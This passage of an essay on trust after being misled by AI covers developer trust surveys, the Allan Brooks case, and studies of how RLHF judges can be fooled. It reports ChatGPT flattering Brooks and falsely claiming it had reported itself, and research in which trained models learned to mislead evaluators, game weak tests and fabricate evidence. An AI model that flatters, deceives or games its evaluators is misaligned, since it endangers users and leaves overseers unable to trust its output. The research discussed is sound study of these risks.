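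Heavier use may reduce trust, because people who use a tool more will see more of its errors. New users could also lower the average if they were sceptics whose employers or colleagues had pushed them into trying AI, but there are too few of them to explain the whole drop. Suppose that only people who used AI tools or planned to were asked about trust, and that the 76 in every hundred who fitted that description in 2024 kept their opinions. Adding eight newcomers who all distrusted AI would lower trust from 43 per cent to 39, still well above the reported 33.

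This calculation treats the two years' respondents as the same people, but they are not. Developers choose whether to take part, and Our World in Data warns that those who do may not represent developers in general. The number who answered the question about use has ranged from 26,004 to 67,237, depending on the year. If developers annoyed with AI were more likely to fill in the 2025 survey, measured trust would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

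There are hints that bad experiences contributed. ADTmag reports that developers' main complaint is about output that is "almost right", code that looks plausible and even compiles but still wastes their time. That is close to a misleading explanation. According to The Decoder, experienced developers are the most distrustful, with 20 per cent saying they highly distrust AI tools. But they are also the most likely to notice a fault before it fools them. People can lose trust in a machine after seeing it err, even if they never believed the error, as in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

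To link the fall in trust to being misled, Stack Overflow would need to survey the same developers repeatedly, asking whether they had accepted faulty code that they later had to fix and how well they think they can review code. The published results don't distinguish developers who distrust an AI tool's accuracy because they think its code is usually bad from those who think they can't reliably spot the bad parts. We also can't infer from a developer's distrust whether she checks every line or is simply uneasy about the lines she doesn't check.

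### Allan Brooks

A few people have described at length what happened after they discovered that a chatbot had misled them. The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times report, is based on his full conversation history with ChatGPT.

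In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi and then offered some loose thoughts about mathematics and time, which ChatGPT praised as revolutionary. Over the next 21 days he spent 300 hours in the conversation, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. On ChatGPT's advice, he warned government agencies in Canada and the United States.

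He was sceptical at first. He told ChatGPT that he hadn't finished high school, and he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times. Each time, its answer reassured him. The answers encouraged his hunch that he had an interesting idea and persuaded him to abandon the sounder hunch that a man with his education was unlikely to have overturned mathematics.

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a long profile in the magazine Toronto Life, describes how Brooks found out that ChatGPT had misled him. Almost none of the experts he had contacted replied, which made him uneasy. He had already asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about his theory, but in a way that invited praise, and its answer compared him to Einstein. On 24 May he asked again with a neutral, hypothetical question, and Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero. He then spent half an hour passing each chatbot's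 messages to the other until he could no longer believe ChatGPT.

At that point he doubted ChatGPT because of Gemini's answer, so his distrust had not spread to AI advice in general. But Gemini was not necessarily the better adviser. When the Times reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue parts of his ChatGPT conversation, both were encouraging in much the same way as ChatGPT. Gemini's advantage on 24 May was that it received the whole story at once rather than over weeks.

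Brooks then wrote to ChatGPT that it had made him believe he was a genius, when he was "just a fool with dreams and a phone", and that it had failed in its purpose. He was contrasting himself with a genius, so by "fool" he may have meant that his judgement was bad, or only that he was an ordinary man, as he had thought before ChatGPT persuaded him otherwise. The word therefore doesn't prove that he had lost trust in himself. Without a measure of his confidence from April, we can't tell whether it had fallen below its April level.

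The experience later left him worried that he had an undiagnosed mental illness, which is clearer evidence of self-doubt. In July he began seeing a therapist, who told him he did not have one. But a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use mattered, and he disagreed. Brooks told NPR, in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), that he had felt shame and embarrassment and had suicidal thoughts. His reaction is a poor guide to how people react to getting a reading-comprehension question wrong, because they have far less to recover from.

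After Brooks stopped believing in the mathematics, he still relied on some of what ChatGPT told him about itself. He asked it to report itself to its maker, OpenAI, and it replied that it had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, went through the conversation and established that this was false (Fortune, 2025). Brooks also sent OpenAI a complaint himself, so he can't have been sure of the reply. But when he began contacting lawyers, he took along reports in which ChatGPT explained how it had misled him. People who catch an adviser in a falsehood may still believe its account of what it did wrong, even though a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user says will admit fault as readily as it gives praise.

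Over the following months, Brooks publicly put most of the blame on ChatGPT. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed the product to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. He has called it a dangerous machine without guardrails, and according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, he has largely stopped using AI, so his distrust eventually spread from ChatGPT to AI generally. His lawsuit and his paid job at the Human Line Project, an organisation that supports people with similar experiences, both give him reasons to emphasise the company's part in what happened. He may believe everything he says and still have private doubts about himself that he wouldn't raise in a lawsuit.

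### Hearing that others were misled

Meeting others in the Human Line's support group may help people shift the blame from themselves to a chatbot. The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, told The Hustle that it helps with "self-shaming", because members see that the others are neither crazy nor stupid and conclude the same about themselves. Jim, whose story appears on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, spent weeks wondering whether his psychotic episode was a freak event connected with his troubled past. He then learned that people around the world had had similar experiences with different chatbots.

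This reasoning is sound as well as comforting, because a mistake that careful people also make is little evidence of carelessness. But a support group contains only people who were fooled or are close to someone who was. A member can learn there that others made the same mistake, but not how many people received the same flattery and ignored it, which he would need to know to judge how unusual his mistake was.

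Another member, James, who asked NPR to use only his middle name, had believed that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer set-up to free it from OpenAI. He realised he had been misled when he read the New York Times article about Brooks and recognised his own story. Unlike Brooks, who used Gemini to test a claim, James had not tested any particular claim, and nobody had argued with him. He now moderates the group with Brooks and values its discussions because people there disagree with him, which ChatGPT seldom did. He seems to have moved some of his trust from a chatbot to other people, but his remarks to NPR don't show how much he trusts his own judgement.

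Accounts like these show that people who discover a chatbot was wrong can feel shame, fear for their own sanity and develop a lasting distrust of AI, but they can't show how often this happens. Reporters meet people who were hurt badly enough to seek help and were willing to talk about it, so the accounts are likely to miss anyone who believed a chatbot's bad theory for an afternoon and then just felt silly. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million. But that figure counts signs of a mental health crisis whatever the cause, and leaves out anyone who was misled and stayed well.

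## What this means for people who oversee persuasive AI

When Allan Brooks trusted ChatGPT's bad advice, he was the one harmed. When a developer hires people to rate an AI system's answers, a rater who falls for a misleading explanation may not be harmed at all, but her mistake affects the system's training. If finding out changes how she judges later answers, that affects the training too.

### What a system learns from its judges

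Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a second model, called a reward model. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, and that its scores then guide the main system's training. The main system can earn higher scores by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

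Suppose a judge approves a share $h$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If the system is right a share $a$ of the time, the share of its answers that she approves is

$$ah + (1-a)f = f + a(h-f)$$

Being right more often therefore raises the system's approval rate only in proportion to $h-f$, the gap between her two approval rates. The table shows this for a system that is right 60 per cent of the time. The first judge is like the reader before she was misled, when she accepted 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. The other two show how being misled might have changed her.

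| Judge | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Extra approval if the system is right 10 points more often | Extra approval if she accepts 10 points more of its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before being misled | 80% | 40% | 4 points | 4 points |
| More sceptical of everything | 60% | 20% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 80% | 20% | 6 points | 4 points |

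General scepticism doesn't change the system's incentives. Accuracy gains the system more approval than persuasion does only if judges get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Becoming more persuasive can also reduce what the system gains from accuracy, which encourages it to become more persuasive still. Once the first judge approves 50 per cent of its wrong answers instead of 40, a ten-point increase in accuracy raises approval by only three points. The table treats accuracy and persuasiveness as equally easy to learn, but on hard questions it is probably easier to learn to sound right than to be right.

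If a judge stops reading arguments and approves whichever answer matches her first judgement, the system gains nothing by mentioning a relevant fact and loses nothing by hiding it. Its best strategy is to guess which answer she already favours. If her first judgements are right 65 per cent of the time, a system that always matches them will also be right 65 per cent of the time, even if it knows the correct answer to every question. In a debate, neither side would have any reason to argue well.

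### Models that learned to convince people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes models more misleading when nobody intends it to. They trained small language models to answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers judged the story answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each.

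| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. On the stories, they learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to stop contradicting themselves. On the programming task, training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so people had to rely more on those tests.

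Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up may account for much of this. The reward model for the story task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. The model being trained received only the beginning of each story, which was too little to answer the question in about 87 per cent of cases. When they repeated the original training, their model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

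They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They tested this in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The newer model also accounts for some of the difference. When they cut the stories short again, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

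The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training misleads people by accident. Yet the faulty set-up shows what a system can learn from a judge who can't see the source text and so can reward an argument only for how it sounds. Wen and colleagues told their critics that human evaluators realistically have limited information. This is true of some raters, though few developers would choose to limit what raters can see. The freelancers did have the passage, and they still approved far more wrong answers after the system's training than before it.

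Other experiments have since found that approval and misleading language rose together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), feedback training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The stowaway argument's use of quotations was an example of paltering.

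*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how a mistrustful judge affects training. The researchers trained small language models to play prosecutors in cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another AI model. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. That belief started at 50 per cent for a neutral juror and 10 per cent for a stubborn one.

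One of these models gave false information in 73 per cent of trials after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one. With the stubborn juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The experiment suggests that scepticism is a poor defence if the judge does not distinguish true claims from false ones, at least when that judge is an AI. The stubborn juror was hard to move only at first, and ended up about 96 per cent convinced. Persuading it was also more rewarding because its belief had further to rise. These details make it hard to conclude that suspicious judges teach models to lie. Wei and colleagues used the same AI model to audit the transcripts for fabrications, so the juror may have missed them more because of its role or what it was shown than because it couldn't recognise them.

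Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the prosecutor could succeed without lying. The best results came from telling the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable and penalising the others. Someone has to detect fabrications to penalise them, which was feasible here because every trial came with a list of the evidence.

### How persuasive current systems are

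In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text conversation and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had voted on which policies to argue for and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

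In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 and no longer outperformed debaters who had practised against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in its review of earlier work, also names factual richness as a main source of persuasive power, but reports conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

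Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a person who tried to check 37 claims would have had about 23 seconds for each.

These people were forming opinions on policy, so they had no correct answer to find. A judge with a source text is better placed to reach the right verdict. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a judge usually gives her verdict right after reading the argument, so the AI is trained on verdicts given when the effect is strongest.

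### Opposing arguments about COVID-19

A second adviser might do some of the checking for her. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about the disease, such as one about how well homemade masks block viruses, were true. They recorded a first judgement, then questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant over three rounds. All the advisers could cite reference sources.

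Judges' final answers were right 70.1 per cent of the time after debates and 60.0 per cent after consultancies. Readers can use the published figures on first and final answers to calculate where debate's advantage came from.

| Set-up | Right first judgements given up | Wrong first judgements corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 15% | 45% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 31% | 46% |
| Consultancy, when the consultant disagreed with the judge | 51% | 75% |

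Debate corrected about as many mistakes as consultancy did. Its advantage came almost entirely from protecting judges who were right at first. When a lone consultant argued for a wrong answer, these judges gave up the right one half the time, whereas in a debate they also heard someone defend their first answer. If being misled makes people easier to talk out of their next right answer, they would need this kind of support. In the study by Palod and colleagues, too, points for and against an answer helped most when people were unsure they could solve the problem themselves.

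Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, but not by much in absolute terms. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after hearing a lone consultant they would have scored better by always saying 50 per cent.

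There is evidence against debate as well. Among judges with sceptical views of COVID-19, its advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance. The New York University experiments showed no clear benefit from opposing arguments, and Liu and colleagues found that a persuasive style moved judges towards whichever side used it. Judges in those experiments could not question the advisers, which may be part of the reason. Opposing arguments seem worth providing, but a developer can't assume they will help without testing them on the specific task.

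### Before the judge reads an argument

Asking people for their own judgement first takes little effort, and there is some evidence that it protects them, since people in the skin-diagnosis experiment deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. But the protection is weak, because the judges who gave up half their right answers to a misleading consultant had all written down those answers, and how sure they were, beforehand. Rahman and colleagues asked every judge to do this, so their experiment can't show whether judges would have done worse without it.

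Reading the evidence before the argument should help for a related reason. Someone who reads the science-fiction story first may remember the cat when the adviser mentions the rations, but after reading the argument first, they may search the story for a stowaway. The snippets-only results from New York University suggest that evidence can be useful without any argument, but they don't isolate the effect of order. In the pilot for the follow-up experiment, Parrish and colleagues had judges read the arguments or snippets first and the passage last. To test the effect of order, researchers would need to give two groups the same material in opposite orders. The main obstacle to reading the evidence first is time. Judges who have time to read everything need an adviser less, and the freelancers hired by Wen and colleagues had only three minutes with a long passage.

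Judges could also be more accurate if they knew how often the arguments are false. Take a judge who finds 80 per cent of true arguments convincing and 40 per cent of false ones. If one argument in ten is false, one she finds convincing has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If nine in ten are false, the chance is 18 per cent. Without knowing the rate, she can't tell how far to trust an argument that convinces her.

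A vaguer warning may do little. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. According to earlier research that Smith and colleagues review, disclosure can backfire because people may feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, or may recognise manipulation without changing what they do. The DISARM warnings worked much better, but they identified manipulation in particular replies. A stated rate also goes out of date as the system's accuracy changes during training, so developers would have to keep measuring it.

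### How to pay judges and what to tell them afterwards

Paying judges to abstain when they were unsure reduced wrong answers in the New York University follow-up, though it reduced right ones too. Other pay schemes encourage people to claim certainty they don't have. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a fully confident verdict that was right, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for saying they were unsure. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. The researchers discouraged unsure answers deliberately, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

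Developers also have to decide how to score a judge's abstention when training the system. If it counts as a success for an adviser defending a wrong answer, as it did in the New York University follow-up, the adviser is rewarded for confusing the judge. If developers leave abstentions out of the training data, the system learns nothing from the questions its judges were most doubtful about, which may be the ones that matter most.

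Feedback has better support than most of these practices, because feedback exercises added to misinformation games improved people's ability to recognise real news as well as false news. A little feedback may not be enough, however. The judges recruited by Liu and colleagues did a practice round with immediate feedback, and the persuasive styles still swayed them, although it is unknown how they would have judged without the practice. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer, which is rarely possible for the questions where developers most need human judges.

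Developers can partly get around this by mixing in cases whose answers they know. These cases give each judge some feedback and let developers estimate her two approval rates, $h$ and $f$. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* reports that most major papers on feedback training don't state how often raters agree with one another, so such checks would be an improvement. But estimating $f$ to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred wrong arguments, so a developer would usually have to pool results from several judges.

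The known cases must also resemble the errors that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a model with deliberately planted misbehaviour, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model. People might have the same trouble if they practise only on arguments that somebody wrote for the exercise.

A debrief can do more than tell a judge that she was misled. Suppose it also tells her that her first judgement was right, that the adviser was instructed to argue against it, and that 60 per cent of other judges also changed their minds. By the reasoning about evidence set out earlier, she then has little reason to trust her hunches less, and the other judges' mistakes make her own weaker evidence of poor judgement. An experiment comparing debriefs with and without these details would show how much they matter.

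### Whether to show judges false arguments on purpose

Judges will meet misleading explanations anyway, so it is better that they meet some when the stakes are low and they are told the correct answer afterwards. A judge can then learn, for example, that genuine quotations can leave out a relevant detail, such as a cat. Researchers also cannot measure $f$ without false arguments.

Practice with false arguments may teach people to stop reading the arguments, as some of the New York University workers did. If too many of the arguments are false, judges can also become too suspicious for a job in which most answers are right.

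Exposing judges to misleading arguments is easier to justify when they also see plenty of sound ones, learn which were which, and know that the mix in practice sessions differs from the mix on the job. Teaching people how models are trained is a milder alternative. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants act as a model and choose whichever response a reward model preferred, and they may notice that persuasive or personalised responses tend to rank higher. Noticing this gives them a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't show them how to tell which argument is false.

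### How to measure success

Developers need to report acceptance of right and wrong arguments separately, because otherwise blanket distrust could look like an improvement. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo and colleagues in which several measures against overreliance reduced it without making people's reliance more appropriate. The published figures for Rahman and colleagues' consultancies imply that judges sided with 84 per cent of the consultants who were right and 63 per cent of those who were wrong. This gives a d′, a measure of how well the judges told the two apart, of about 0.7.

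To test the effect of being misled, researchers could randomly assign people to read misleading or honest arguments, then tell half of each group the right answers. Participants would rate how much they trust their first judgements, their ability to weigh arguments, and the adviser. They would give these ratings before reading the arguments, after reading them, and again after half had been told the answers. The researchers would need the honest-argument group because a hard task alone can lower people's confidence. They would also need the people who aren't told the answers, because persuasion may change people's trust in themselves before they learn they were misled.

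All participants would then answer more questions, some with the same adviser, some with a different one and some alone. The advisers would be right on a known share of these questions. Each kind of doubt should produce a different pattern in the participants' answers.

| What people doubt after finding out | Arguments from the same adviser | Arguments from other advisers | Answers without an adviser |
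|---|---|---|---|
| This adviser | They accept fewer | They accept as many as before | As confident as before |
| AI advice in general | They accept fewer | They accept fewer from AI systems, but not from people | As confident as before |
| Their ability to weigh arguments | They accept fewer | They accept fewer, even from people | As confident as before |
| Their first judgements | They give up their own answer more often | They give up their own answer more often | Less confident |

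Real people may have several of these doubts at once, and the effects on their choices can cancel out, as Lee and Moray's comparison implies. Researchers therefore need the ratings as well as the choices. They should also record how long people spend on each argument, because a judge who has stopped reading can still give plausible verdicts.

The questions would need to be asked again weeks later. In the American experiment on false news, the effect of two fact-checking posts disappeared within a week, and people who rate answers for a living repeatedly learn of their mistakes over months.
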